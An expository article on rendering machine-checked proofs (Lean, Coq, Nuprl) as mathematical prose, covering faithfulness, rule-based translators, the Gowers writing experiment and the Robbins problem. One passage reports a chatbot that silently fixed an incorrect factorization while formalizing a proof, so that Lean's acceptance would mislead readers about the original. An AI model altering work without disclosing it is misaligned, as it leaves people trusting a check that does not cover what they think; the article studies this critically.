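# Rendering formal machine proofs as readable mathematical prose

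## From a machine-checked proof to a readable one

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, of which Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are the best known. AI systems now write them too, often at lengths no person would attempt. The computer's check makes a proof very reliable, but it doesn't make the proof readable. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

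Since the 1970s people have tried to translate formal proofs into ordinary mathematical prose, at first with fixed rules and lately with language models. If the resulting prose is false or unpleasant to read, the failure is obvious. It is easier to miss when the prose is correct, reads well and proves the right theorem, but has little to do with the proof that the computer checked. The school formula 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 shows how this can happen.

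### What the kernel checks

Lean and Rocq treat a proof as a kind of expression, and every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof of a proposition P has the type P. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, one member proving P and the other proving Q, so swapping the members gives a proof of "Q and P". In lecture notes from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, this whole proof is an expression of a few symbols. Such an expression is called a proof term. Checking a proof means checking that its term has the type the theorem requires, which is mechanical work.

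The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that checks proofs. According to the Lean manual, Lean's kernel does nothing else, and bugs outside it don't put theorems at risk. The manual's chapter on proof-building commands, *Tactic Proofs*, explains that a faulty command leads at worst to a confusing error message. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same division of labour. The teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares Lean's design with Isabelle's, in which programs can obtain a theorem only by calling a few trusted inference functions, so the system need not keep a proof term. In both designs, a small part of the system decides whether to accept a proof found by the larger, fallible part.

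### The script, the goal states and the proof term

For a serious theorem, nearly all users write a script of tactics rather than writing the proof term by hand. Tactics are commands that each carry out one or more steps, and Lean builds the term from the script. Here is a script for the sum formula, adapted from an induction proof in *Elementary Number Theory*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook.

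```lean
theorem sum_formula (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i = n * (n + 1) / 2 := by
  have doubled : 2 * ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), i = n * (n + 1) := by
    induction n with
    | zero => simp
    | succ k ih =>
      rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, mul_add, ih]
      ring
  omega
```

The first two lines state the theorem. `Finset.range (n + 1)` is the set of natural numbers below n + 1, so the sum is 0 + 1 + ... + n. `have` introduces an intermediate claim, named `doubled`, that twice the sum is n(n + 1). `induction` splits this claim into a case for 0 and a case for k + 1. The remaining tactics do the calculations: `simp` simplifies using a set of known equations, `rw` rewrites the goal using the equations in the brackets, `ring` proves identities that follow from the usual laws of addition and multiplication, and `omega` proves statements of linear arithmetic over whole numbers.

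A reader who knows all this still cannot see what the tactics act on. At every point of a script there is a goal state, consisting of what one may assume and what remains to prove. At the start of the case for k + 1 it looks like this:

```lean
k : ℕ
ih : 2 * ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (k + 1), i = k * (k + 1)
⊢ 2 * ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (k + 1 + 1), i = (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1)
```

The assumptions stand above the sign ⊢, and the goal follows it. The line beginning `ih` is the induction hypothesis, the claim for k. Now `rw` does three things in order. It splits the last term off the sum, multiplies out the 2, and replaces twice the shorter sum by k(k + 1), as the induction hypothesis allows. That leaves

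```lean
⊢ k * (k + 1) + 2 * (k + 1) = (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1)
```

and `ring` finishes the case. None of these formulas is in the file. Lean computes them as it runs the script and shows them in a side panel, the Infoview, which *Explorable Proofs* (2026) lists among the features that help people understand a formal proof. Without that panel the reader has to play Lean's part in their head. Some teachers copy the goal states into the file as comments, as the exercise page *Sum of arithmetic progression* (2024) does.

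The script produces a proof term, which a user can display with the command `#print`. The term for the claim `doubled` has a simple outline. It applies the principle of induction to a proof for 0 and to a function that takes any k, together with a proof for k, and returns a proof for k + 1. Inside that function, however, the single word `ring` has become a long chain of appeals to the laws of arithmetic. The term therefore includes most of what a reader wants to see and the script leaves out, but in a form that is hard to read.

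### Why scripts are hard to read

The mathematicians Kyle Miller and Patrick Massot, who have built a translator from Lean to English, assume that fully written formal proofs are long and unilluminating. In their slides, *Informalizing formalized mathematics using the Lean theorem prover* (2023), they describe proof scripts as the computer's version of the recipes that mathematicians already write in place of proofs, such as "by a straightforward calculation". But a script for a computer dwells on points that no mathematician would mention and skips others that a mathematician would want to see.

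The fussy points often come from how Lean defines ordinary operations. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 1 − 2 + 2 equals 2. Iocta (2024), a user of the Lean community's online forum, ran into this in *sum_range_id proof* while proving the sum formula. One step needed the equation (n − 1 − i) + i = n − 1, which would need no comment on paper. In Lean, Iocta first had to prove that i is at most n − 1, and asked in a note beside the lines whether this had to be so complicated. Another user explained that it did. Division of natural numbers has a similar quirk because it rounds down, which is why the script above proves the doubled claim first and the textbook chapter recommends clearing denominators as a general habit.

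At other points the script is too brief. The tactic `grind`, a powerful general-purpose prover, is a good example. In *Proving equations with divisions?*, Chu (2025) asked how to finish a proof of the sum formula. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied with a three-line induction over the rational numbers, where division behaves properly, and ended it with `grind`. Another user joked that "Using grind is cheating", and Buzzard produced a version with two weaker tactics in its place. Here `grind` hides only a line of school algebra, but in research mathematics it may hide more. *Lean*, an overview of the system, shows `grind` settling a problem from quantum algebra with several polynomial equations in a single step, and points out that closing a goal in one step instead of fifty makes the search much easier for an AI prover. That is surely right, but a reader who wants to know why the equations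 lead to the result can no longer see the fifty steps.

Miller and Massot draw a further consequence, which they call the Laziness Principle. People write Lean proofs mainly for the computer, so one cannot assume that the lemmas and arguments given to a tactic are there because they explain anything. The writer may have tried different lemmas until the goal disappeared, then left whatever worked in the file. A translator who renders every lemma in the list may therefore give weight to some that are there by accident.

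### Informalization and autoformalization

Informalization is the translation of a formal statement or proof into ordinary mathematical language. Miller and Massot want it because it would open formal mathematics to people without special training, allow documents in which readers click on a step to see more detail, and supply matched pairs of formal and informal proofs for training language models.

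The reverse is autoformalization, in which a machine translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language. Much recent work translates only statements, but a smaller body of work translates whole proofs. One such paper, *LeanSide* (2026), describes a system for students who write proofs in plain language. It identifies the difficulty as faithfulness, meaning whether the formal proof keeps the content and organization of the informal reasoning. The same difficulty arises in turning formal proofs into prose. *AIProver* (2026) includes the instructions its developers gave a language model for turning Lean proofs into English. The instructions require standard mathematical prose, forbid facts absent from the formal proof, and rank faithfulness to that proof above elegance.

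Informalization is more prone to undetected errors than autoformalization, though. Autoformalization produces a file that Lean will at least reject if it fails to prove the formal theorem. No kernel exists to check the English paragraph that informalization produces, so someone has to read it.

### Three proofs in prose

What might such a paragraph look like for the script above? The most literal kind of informalization is verbalization, which puts each formal step into words and leaves the organization of the proof alone:

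> Let n be a natural number. We claim that twice the sum of i over range(n + 1) equals n(n + 1), and argue by induction on n. When n = 0, the claim holds by simplification. For the successor case, let k be a natural number and assume that twice the sum of i over range(k + 1) equals k(k + 1). We must show that twice the sum of i over range(k + 1 + 1) equals (k + 1)(k + 1 + 1). Splitting off the last term turns the left side into twice the total of k + 1 and the sum of i over range(k + 1). Multiplying out the 2 and applying the hypothesis gives k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1). By the laws of arithmetic, this equals the right side, which proves the claim. The theorem follows by linear arithmetic.

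This is accurate and rather tiring. A mathematician who had understood the script would write something closer to a readable induction proof:

> For n = 0 both sides are 0. Suppose the formula holds for k. Adding k + 1 to both sides gives 1 + 2 + ... + k + (k + 1) = k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, which is the formula for k + 1.

There is also the pairing argument, which many people learn at school along with a story about the young Gauss:

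> If we write the sum S as 1 + 2 + ... + n and, underneath it, backwards as n + (n − 1) + ... + 1, each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. So 2S = n(n + 1), and S = n(n + 1)/2.

The pairing argument is arguably the best written of the three. It is correct and short, and it shows where the factor n + 1 comes from. But it is not the proof in the file. The script has no reversed sum or columns, and it gets from k to k + 1 by a device that the pairing argument never uses. Someone who asked how Lean had proved the formula and received this argument would be misled about what the file contains.

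People who work with Lean notice the difference. In *Proving sum(range n) == n(n+1)/2 without induction*, Fohl (2025) describes working through a tutorial proof by induction and disliking it because it did not match the picture Fohl remembered from school, in which two staircases of blocks, one upside down on top of the other, form a rectangle n wide and n + 1 high. Fohl spent days trying to write that proof in Lean and gave up after more than 100 lines. Within half an hour, another user, Aaron Liu, supplied a version of about ten lines that adds the sum to its own reversal, term by term, and counts the equal terms.

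The pairing argument can also be a formal proof: it is the one in Mathlib, the large shared library of formal mathematics for Lean, and Iocta copied out that version for comparison. If the script had been Mathlib's, the pairing paragraph would have been the faithful account and the readable induction proof the unfaithful one. Whether prose preserves a proof depends on which formal proof it is meant to render, so readers can't judge this from the prose alone.

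### Same theorem, same argument, same steps

The example shows three degrees to which prose can preserve a formal proof. At the lowest, the prose proves the same theorem. At the next, it also gives the same argument, using the same main lemmas and constructions and drawing the conclusion from them in the same way. At the highest, it also has the same steps, so each step of the script has a counterpart in the text, in the same order. The verbalization preserves the steps. The readable induction proof preserves the argument, though it drops the doubling and does in one line of algebra what the script does with several tactics. The pairing argument preserves only the theorem, and presenting prose of this kind as a rendering of the formal proof is a substitution of one argument for another.

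Because Lean's division rounds down, the formal theorem states that the sum equals n(n + 1)/2 rounded down to a whole number. All three prose versions state exact equality, which is slightly stronger. This is harmless here because n(n + 1) is always even, and the script proves the exact version along the way, under the name `doubled`. With a less familiar theorem, a translator could strengthen or weaken the statement this way without noticing.

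The middle degree matters most to a mathematician and is also the hardest to pin down. Fohl asked where the induction was in Liu's proof, which has none on its surface. Liu answered that it was in the lemmas. For example, the rule for adding two sums term by term needs a proof by induction. Another participant guessed that 90% of the steps relied on induction somewhere underneath, and Buzzard observed that even stating the formula formally requires recursion, to define the dots between 1 and n. Fohl wanted to keep the induction in the preparation and out of the core of the proof, and Liu's version does that. The two proofs therefore differ at the level of their main lemmas. The difference disappears only if one unfolds every lemma down to the axioms, where both are proofs by induction and nearly all arithmetic looks alike.

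The definition is harder to apply to a script that proves the formula by citing it. The exercise page *Proofs of "∑i<n. i = n(n-1)/2"* (2024) gives five Lean proofs of the closely related formula for the sum of the numbers below n, and the last is only the name of the theorem in Mathlib. That proof contains no argument to render, so a translator has to decide whether to follow the reference into the library, which uses the pairing argument. A writer who supplied an induction from memory would again be substituting a different proof.

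### What Lean's acceptance covers

When Lean accepts the script, it has checked the script's proof term against the formal statement. The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof, which the kernel checks, from what the theorem's statement means, which people have to judge. To guard against invalid proofs, the manual describes precautions such as listing the axioms a proof relies on, which exposes any gap filled with the placeholder `sorry`. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output, it recommends building the proof in isolation and checking that it proves the intended statement.

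These precautions are warranted. A release note for Lean (2026), dated 28 July, reports a fix for a kernel bug that could have let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Still, such bugs are rare, and independent versions of the kernel can check a proof a second time. The remaining assurance is very strong, but it covers only the formal proof, not anything written about it.

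Under a rule called proof irrelevance, Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the induction and the pairing argument are interchangeable in Lean. A passed check therefore doesn't show which of them is in the file.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows the consequences of this for translation from prose to Lean. In one trial, a chatbot was given an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², swapping the multiplicities of the two roots. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the factorization without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took this to mean that the original proof was correct would have been misled. In a second trial, the chatbot was given a correct proof that the sum of the diagonal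 entries of A² is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. That proof changed to a basis in which A is diagonal and added up the squares of the eigenvalues. The chatbot's Lean proof left the matrix as it was and added up the squares of all its entries. Bastounis et al. call this a completely different proof. That seems a little strong, since both proofs end in a sum of squares, but the Lean version does omit the change of basis, which was the main idea of the original.

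Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much larger case, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which was released in September 2026 as a paper with a Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five. Another estimate has a different bound and a different derivation in Lean. They argue that the Lean proof can't show the paper to be right, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In a paper on a new proof checker, Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, the logician Thierry Coquand proposes recording which definitions the checker has to open at each step and comparing them with those the text uses. He says this gives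 evidence about whether the proof and the text correspond, but could still miss a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues reject informalization, translating the accepted Lean proof back into English, as a shortcut for checking that the proof matches the paper. Before comparing the new English text with the paper, someone would have to establish that it was faithful to the Lean proof, which is the original problem in the opposite direction.

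## Translation by fixed rules, from Coq in 1995 to Lean

A program can turn a formal proof into prose without a language model. It works through the proof piece by piece, and a programmer has written a rule for each kind of piece that determines the words to print. Given the induction proof of the sum formula, the program could never print the pairing argument, because all its mathematics comes from the formal proof and the rules. But its output tends to be long and to give every step the same weight.

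### One sentence for each part of a proof term

*Extracting text from proofs* (Coscoy, Kahn and Théry, 1995) described an early translator for Coq, as Rocq was then called. It worked from the proof term instead of the tactic script. According to *Verbalization of High-Level Formal Proofs* (Holland-Minkley, Barzilay and Constable, 1999), Coscoy, Kahn and Théry avoided the script because it may contain trial and error or facts that the finished proof doesn't need, and because the available tactics change as a system develops. They conceded that the script holds valuable information about the reasoning.

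A proof term consists mostly of function applications and function definitions. In *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), the computer scientist Aarne Ranta follows the 1995 work and gives a rule for translating each. When a lemma is applied to proofs, the program prints the text of those proofs, then the word "By", the lemma's name and the resulting statement. When a function takes a hypothesis, the program introduces the hypothesis, prints the text of the function's body and states the conclusion. Because the parts of a term are themselves terms, the program can apply the same two rules recursively.

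The manual of Coq has a good small example, the principle of double induction. Let R be a relation between natural numbers. Suppose that R(0, m) holds for every m (call this H), that R(n + 1, 0) holds for every n (H0), and that R(n, m) always implies R(n + 1, m + 1) (H1). Then R holds for every pair. In current notation, the core of the proof term is

```coq
nat_ind (fun n0 => forall m, R n0 m)
  H
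  (fun n0 H2 m =>
     nat_ind (fun n1 => R (S n0) n1)
       (H0 n0)
       (fun n1 _ => H1 n0 n1 (H2 n1))
       m)
  n
```

Here `nat_ind` is ordinary induction. It takes the claim, a proof for 0, a proof of the step from one number to the next, and the number to which the claim is applied. `S n0` means n0 + 1. In the translator's older notation, `(m:nat)(R n m)` means that R(n, m) holds for every m, and the letter O is zero. The translator printed the following, shown here without the case headings and some connecting lines.

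| Part of the proof term | Text printed for it |
|---|---|
| outer `nat_ind`, applied to `n` | We will prove (m:nat)(R n m) by induction on n. |
| `H` | We use H. |
| `fun n0 H2 m` | We know an element n0 of nat such that (m:nat)(R n0 m) (H2). |
| inner `nat_ind`, applied to `m` | We will prove (R (S n0) m) by induction on m. |
| `H0 n0` | From H0 we obtain (R (S n0) O). |
| `fun n1 _` | We know an element n1 of nat such that (R (S n0) n1) (H3). |
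| `H1 n0 n1 (H2 n1)` | From H2 we obtain (R n0 n1). We apply now H1. |

This text follows the steps of the formal proof about as closely as prose can, but that may tell a reader little. The second induction only separates the case m = 0 from the case where m is a successor, and a mathematician would have written it as a case distinction. The proof never uses the induction hypothesis, so the term has an underscore in place of its name. The translator names it H3 anyway, and H3 does not appear in the text again.

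In *Natural*, the manual chapter on the translator, Coscoy calls its output "mainly a paraphrase of the formal proofs" and lists three kinds of hint that users could give to adjust it. They could suppress a lemma's name, so that "Using lem1 with H we get B" lost its first two words. They could merge repeated steps, so that when a proof split "A or (B or C)" into two cases and then split the second case again, the translator printed a single list of three cases. They could also hide the unfolding of a definition. Apart from a short default list, someone had to declare every lemma or definition that the text should pass over. The translator also worked on unfinished proofs. In an example from Coq's *Activating Natural*, it fills each gap with "Imagine a proof of" and the missing statement.

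According to *Coqatoo* (2017), the two programs that ran this translator are no longer available or maintained. The last version of the later one dates from 2003. Coqatoo is a replacement translator for Coq that goes back to using the tactics as its source.

### PROVERB: larger steps first, then a plan

Many automatic provers of the 1990s produced proofs that even mathematicians found hard to follow. A common remedy was to convert them to natural deduction, a system of elementary rules such as modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "P implies Q". This makes each step easy but produces far too many steps. A 1987 example by Felty and Dale Miller, a proof that there are infinitely many primes, twice justifies a step "by modus ponens". Ganesalingam and Gowers remark in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) that no human mathematician would bother to write that.

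*PROVERB* (Xiaorong Huang, 1994) describes a system of the same name that rewrites a proof before putting it into words. The system replaces groups of natural deduction steps with single steps at what Huang called the assertion level, where each step applies a definition or a theorem. Suppose a proof contains the facts that x is in A and that A is a subset of B. In natural deduction, one unfolds the definition of a subset, applies the resulting general statement to x, and then uses modus ponens to get that x is in B. At the assertion level this is one step, "x is in B, since A is a subset of B".

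The program must then put the steps in order. Any order works as long as each step comes after the ones it depends on. Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts* combines two methods for choosing one. The first divides the task of presenting a proof into the tasks of presenting its subproofs. The second picks the next intermediate conclusion by its connection to the local focus, Huang's term for what the text has just established. *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG* describes two components that then turn the ordered steps into text. One chooses phrasings and merges related statements into one sentence, and the other produces the grammatical sentences.

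PROVERB therefore keeps the argument of the formal proof but no longer matches it step by step. This seems worthwhile, and people do the same whenever they write up a proof. Holland-Minkley and colleagues objected that the regrouping takes a lot of time and often needs rules of thumb about what to leave out. They thought there was an easier way to get steps of the right size.

### Nuprl: using the steps the user chose

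Nuprl is a proof assistant from Cornell University in which users write proofs with tactics. Holland-Minkley and colleagues noticed that each tactic a user picks is roughly the size of a step a person would take. Their sample proof has a handful of tactic steps, which expand into 674 primitive steps.

To test the idea, the researchers had nine participants, from Nuprl experts to complete newcomers, read formal proofs on the web and put them into English. The fourteen proofs all covered basic facts about integer arithmetic, and the participants produced 52 translations with 352 sentences. The researchers then matched sentences to proof steps. Of 280 matches, 64% paired one step with one sentence. Including matches that paired one step with two sentences or two steps with one sentence brings the total to 91%. About half of the matches that weren't one-to-one arose because people added a sentence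 to say what the cases were or skipped cases as analogous.

These figures support the method, though perhaps less than they seem to. The proofs came from a library written to be readable. The participants were also translating a proof they had in front of them, and translators probably stay fairly close to the original. People explaining the same theorems from scratch might have divided them up differently.

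Holland-Minkley and colleagues used the translations to list the kinds of things people say in proofs, such as introducing variables, opening a case or calling a step trivial. Their program walks through the tree of tactic steps, classifies each step by this list and prints a suitable sentence. For instance, it treats a step with several subgoals as a case distinction. When the tactics don't contain the information it needs, the program goes back to Nuprl. It searches the primitive proof for a false hypothesis to check whether a case ended in a contradiction. It also has Nuprl rerun the reasoning of one case on another, and prints that the two are analogous only if the rerun succeeds.

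"Trivial" was harder, because people disagree about what is trivial. The program calls a step trivial if Nuprl's general-purpose tactic `Auto` proved it, on the grounds that users of a readable library call `Auto` only when they find the rest of the proof obvious. That may hold for elementary arithmetic, but it would be a poor rule for a modern Lean proof, where `grind` may have proved the hard part.

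Holland-Minkley and colleagues ran the program on 37 proofs and report that it produced an accurate and readable text each time. Their published sample is a proof that (a ∸ b) ∸ c = a ∸ (b + c) for integers a and b and a natural number c, where a ∸ b is the larger of a − b and 0. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers also stops at 0. On paper, one would say that the left side is the largest of a − b − c, −c and 0, and that −c makes no difference because it is never above 0.

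The formal proof takes nearly this route, but at the end it distinguishes the cases −c ≤ 0 and 0 < −c. The second case can't occur, since c is a natural number, and the formal proof eliminates it by asserting that c = 0 and substituting. The generated text calls the first case trivial and then works through the impossible one with two rewritings. It doesn't mention that c = 0, so a reader is unlikely to realize that the case is empty. One formula also omits one of the maximum's two arguments, perhaps because the researchers still had to insert formulas and lemma names by hand. "Accurate" is therefore a little generous for this example, though the error is limited. The text follows the formal proof's argument, including its clumsy ending, but leaves out a step.

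### Lean: prose that the reader can unfold

Lean had nothing comparable for a long time. When a user asked on the community forum whether a program could turn tactic proofs into natural language, Massot answered that none existed but some people, himself included, very much wanted one. In the same thread (Fourie 2022, *Translation to natural language*), another participant called rule-based translation "really hard to get right" in either direction and considered human translation the best method so far. A year later, Miller and Massot presented a prototype.

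Their program turns a Lean file into an interactive web page. It reads both the script and the proof term. As Lean runs a script, it records what the editor will need when a user points at a word or moves to a line. This record contains every tactic, proof term and goal state. Its nesting only roughly follows the structure of the proof, because many tactics produce side goals that the script deals with later. The program therefore first has to work out which steps belong together.

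The program takes assumptions from the goal state, where Lean lists them one per line. One line may introduce a function f from X to Y, and a later line may contain the assumption that f is injective. For each line, a handler decides which object the line is about and attaches the information to it as a noun, an adjective or an added phrase. The two lines about f become one sentence, "Let f : X → Y be an injective function." If two neighbouring objects have compatible descriptions, the program introduces them together.

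The program explains the steps of the proof using what Miller and Massot call tactic describers. A describer is code for one tactic that receives that tactic's part of the record and returns an explanation, which may contain further explanations. For the `induction` tactic in the script for the sum formula, a describer would have to write the sentence announcing the induction, find the two resulting goals, introduce k and the induction hypothesis from the goal state of the second, and leave places for the text of both cases. It would also have to determine whether to handle any side goals immediately.

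Some tactics, including `exact`, `apply` and `refine`, do not need such individual treatment. The program takes the proof term that the tactic produced, reconstructs a sequence of simpler tactics from it, and translates those into English. The describer therefore does not have to imitate the tactic's inner workings. The text also shows what the tactic built rather than what the author typed, in keeping with the Laziness Principle.

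The explanations are nested, so the page can start with a short version and let the reader expand it. In one of Miller and Massot's examples, the page at first states only that (n + 1)² is positive. One click adds the reason, that n + 1 is positive, and another adds the names of the two library lemmas behind it. Readers can also display the goal state at a given point. They can therefore choose their own level of detail, which a textbook has to fix for everybody, and the formal proof guarantees that the supporting detail exists.

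Folding is the best answer so far to the problem of length, but it works better for readers who know what they are looking for. The program shortens the page by hiding the lower levels of the proof, and the trick on which the proof depends may be three clicks down, inside an inequality that looks minor.

Miller and Massot's standard is that the output should be "not wrong". They count ambiguity, omissions and lack of clarity as bugs, but accept them. They decided against a language model because they do not tolerate false statements, and their approach requires manual work as a result. When Miller wrote *From Lean to Natural Language and Back* (2025), people were still writing the handlers for assumptions by hand, and the extensions that translate particular concepts covered mainly topology. Mathlib then had 103,000 definitions and 207,000 theorems. Miller planned to release the program once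 its developers had settled how describers should be written, and said they would need help to cover the library.

### Informath: one grammar for several languages

Each system so far belongs to one proof assistant and, except for Coq's French option, to English. Ranta's project Informath tries to avoid doing the same work for every pair of languages. It translates Agda, Lean and Rocq into Dedukti, a very simple formal language designed as a common meeting point for proof assistants. From Dedukti it goes to a grammar written in Grammatical Framework, Ranta's system for describing several natural languages at once. Pei Huang, Smallbone and Ranta give an example in *Multilingual Autoformalization via Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Symbolically Generated Data* (2025):

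| Language | Statement |
|---|---|
| Lean | `axiom prop20 (n : Nat) (x : even n) : odd (n + 1)` |
| English | Let n ∈ N. Assume that n is even. Then n + 1 is odd. |
| French | Soit n ∈ N. Supposons que n est pair. Alors n + 1 est impair. |
| Swedish | Låt n ∈ N. Anta att n är jämnt. Då är n + 1 udda. |

The grammar has one part shared by all the languages and a separate part for each. The shared part specifies, for example, that an adjective and an expression together make a statement. The English part adds that the verb is "is" or "are" depending on number, and the French part also makes the adjective agree in gender. To introduce a new mathematical concept, a user ideally only has to add a line to a table, giving the concept's formal name and a sample phrase such as "X is distinct from Y".

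Informath first produces a stiff version that follows the formal statement exactly. For the example above, this version begins "For all instances n of natural numbers" and then uses the phrase "we can prove". Further rules shorten and vary it, often producing thousands of versions, which the program ranks by length, complexity and ambiguity. Even logically correct rules can produce ambiguous sentences. When Ranta asked readers what "every number is not even" means, some took it to mean that not all numbers are even, and others that no number is. Informath therefore avoids printing such sentences.

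This works well for statements and definitions. Pei Huang and colleagues generated a collection of over 400,000 examples in less than 30 seconds on a laptop. But the collection contains no proofs, and Ranta describes the treatment of proofs as still largely work in progress. The two basic rules for applications and functions cover every proof in principle, but there is still no way to order the steps and leave some out. Translation into Dedukti also causes trouble, because it makes explicit a lot of bookkeeping that the original system hides. In a case study on a textbook of homotopy type theory, a modern foundation for mathematics, the converted Agda code became so complicated that the author redid the conversion by hand.

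### What rules can and can't decide

In rule-based prose, any lemma in the text is also in the formal proof, so nobody has to compare the two to check whether the translator substituted a better-known argument.

The guarantee holds only if the rules are correct. One sample line in Ranta's paper reads "X is congruent to Y modulo X", where the last letter should be Z. Informath compares the number of arguments in the table with the number in the formal definition, which might catch this slip. It would not catch "X divides Y" entered with X and Y swapped, an error that would make every text about divisibility false. Still, an error in the table appears in the same form everywhere, and having a person check the table once is much better than having to check every generated page.

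Length is the more serious difficulty. Ranta cites an estimate that formalizing a proof makes it 10 to 20 times longer, and concludes that good informalization should drop at least 90% of the formal proof. EXPOUND, a program that Daniel Chester described in 1976, left out certain fixed kinds of step. To decide what to omit, Coq's translator used a list kept by the user, and the Nuprl program used the tactic `Auto`. In all three, whether a step appears depends on its type or on the name of a lemma, and neither has much to do with how important the step is. For example, the tactic `ring` may settle routine algebra in one proof and, in another, a surprising identity that is the proof's main result.

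Alexoudi, Zinn and Bundy (2004) addressed this problem in *English Summaries of Mathematical Proofs*. Their program, ClamNL, was meant to print only the mathematically interesting parts of proofs by induction. The proofs came from Clam, a proof planner, which searches with high-level methods modelled on those of mathematicians, each covering many small steps. ClamNL therefore had information about what mattered before it began translating. Other translators lack this help, and a kernel-checked proof from an unknown source has no such plan.

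Ranta argues that the output of the earlier systems, including Isabelle's language for structured proofs, still tends to become hard to read as statements and proofs grow. The published examples support his view. They are short exercises in arithmetic, logic and elementary topology, and even these take a fair amount of effort to read.

### A prover whose moves can be written up

Mohan Ganesalingam and the mathematician Timothy Gowers built a prover that finds proofs the way people do, so that a written account of its steps would be easier to read than the proofs computers usually find.

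Ganesalingam and Gowers restricted their program to routine problems, which they define as those a good mathematician typically solves easily and without backtracking. The program doesn't backtrack either. At each step it has a list of known facts and a list of targets, and it makes the first possible move in a fixed order of priority. Safe moves come first, such as splitting "P and Q" into two facts. The program next tries reasoning forwards from known facts, then backwards from the target. Unfolding a definition has low priority because it may rule out a simpler argument. As a last resort, the program treats an object it still has to find as already chosen, and settles the choice later.

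One of their examples is the theorem that, if f is a continuous function between metric spaces and U is an open set, then the set f⁻¹(U) of points that f sends into U is also open. After unfolding the target, the program has a point x of f⁻¹(U) and must find a distance δ such that every point closer to x than δ is also in f⁻¹(U). The write-up starts, "Let x be an element of f⁻¹(U)." The next sentence states that f(x) is in U, which the program derives with a stored rule. Forward reasoning from the openness of U then gives a distance η such that every point within η of f(x) is in U. The write-up introduces δ only after this, since the program puts off such choices as long as it can. The program reduces the target to a statement about f(y), uses the continuity of f to get a suitable distance θ, and ends by setting δ = θ. The proof reads like a decent student's answer. The program needs no separate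 stage to regroup or order the steps, because the order in which it finds them is already readable.

Ganesalingam and Gowers demanded that the text faithfully present the program's steps, directly and in the order the program took them. If a program found a short argument after a long search, they wanted the text to show the search as well. They admit that mathematicians don't write this way, and for harder problems they planned two kinds of output, a finished proof and an account of how it was found. Even on easy problems, the demand can put useless steps in the text. For example, when asked to show that the intersection of two subgroups H and K is a subgroup, the program has x in H and needs to prove something about the product xy. It could first deduce that the inverse of x is in H, which is true but doesn't help with the proof.

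The approach has two drawbacks. First, all the problems were well within the reach of existing provers, so the program gave up power for readability. Second, it has no kernel to check its proofs. Ganesalingam and Gowers accepted the ordinary standard, by which a proof is good if a mathematician who reads it finds every step sound. The text therefore faithfully reports the program's moves, but no proof assistant has checked them. The method does not directly help someone who already has a Lean proof and wants to read it.

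Gowers tested the program's proofs on readers of his blog. He posted several proofs of results about metric spaces and asked visitors how well written and understandable they were. The Aperiodical's *Results of Gowers' mathematical writing experiment* reported that this was a ruse. For each result, the program had written one proof, and an undergraduate and a graduate student had written the other two. Gowers then revealed this and held a second round, in which visitors voted on which proof was the computer's. They could say whether they were sure or unsure, or answer that they didn't know. The students had not known what their proofs were for, and the program's developers had designed it to write passable proofs, not to fool anyone.

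A few days into the voting, the news site Hacker News linked to the poll from its front page, and the number of voters more than tripled within hours. Gowers points out in *Answers, results of polls, and a brief description of the program* (2013) that people were discussing the polls by then, so the votes may not have been independent, and that the new voters probably differed from the blog's usual readers. He had recorded the votes shortly before the link appeared, and the proportions changed little afterwards. In the paper, Ganesalingam and Gowers call the program's solutions hard to distinguish from those a human mathematician might write.

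Text generated by fixed rules need not sound mechanical when the proof is short and routine. But voters could judge only how the proofs read. Ganesalingam and Gowers point out that a program could find its proofs by a thoroughly inhuman search and hide this behind a pleasant write-up. They therefore made faithfulness a separate requirement, which readers cannot check from the finished text alone.

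## The Robbins problem: mathematicians rewrite a computer's proof

Ganesalingam and Gowers's program solved only routine problems. In October 1996 EQP, William McCune's theorem prover at Argonne National Laboratory, solved the Robbins problem, which had been open since the 1930s. No person could have repeated its search, but the proof it found was only a few lines long. Mathematicians could rewrite it by hand and decide which parts mattered, something programs with fixed rules do badly.

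### Three equations

A Boolean algebra obeys the usual laws of "or", "and" and "not". The subsets of a fixed set are an example, with x + y for the union of x and y, and n(x) for everything outside x. In 1933 E. V. Huntington showed that all the laws follow from three:

```
x + y = y + x
(x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x
```

Huntington's student Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterwards that a slightly simpler equation could take the place of the third:

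```
n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x
```

For sets, this means that x is what the union of x and y has in common with the union of x and n(y). Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's equation. The Robbins problem is whether every algebra that satisfies this equation and the first two laws (a Robbins algebra) is Boolean. Neither Robbins nor Huntington could solve it, and the logician Alfred Tarski later gave it to many students and colleagues. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, it is not hard to show that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean. Any counterexample would therefore have had to be infinite, and nobody had one to study. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) gives this as one reason why mathematicians had so little intuition about the problem.

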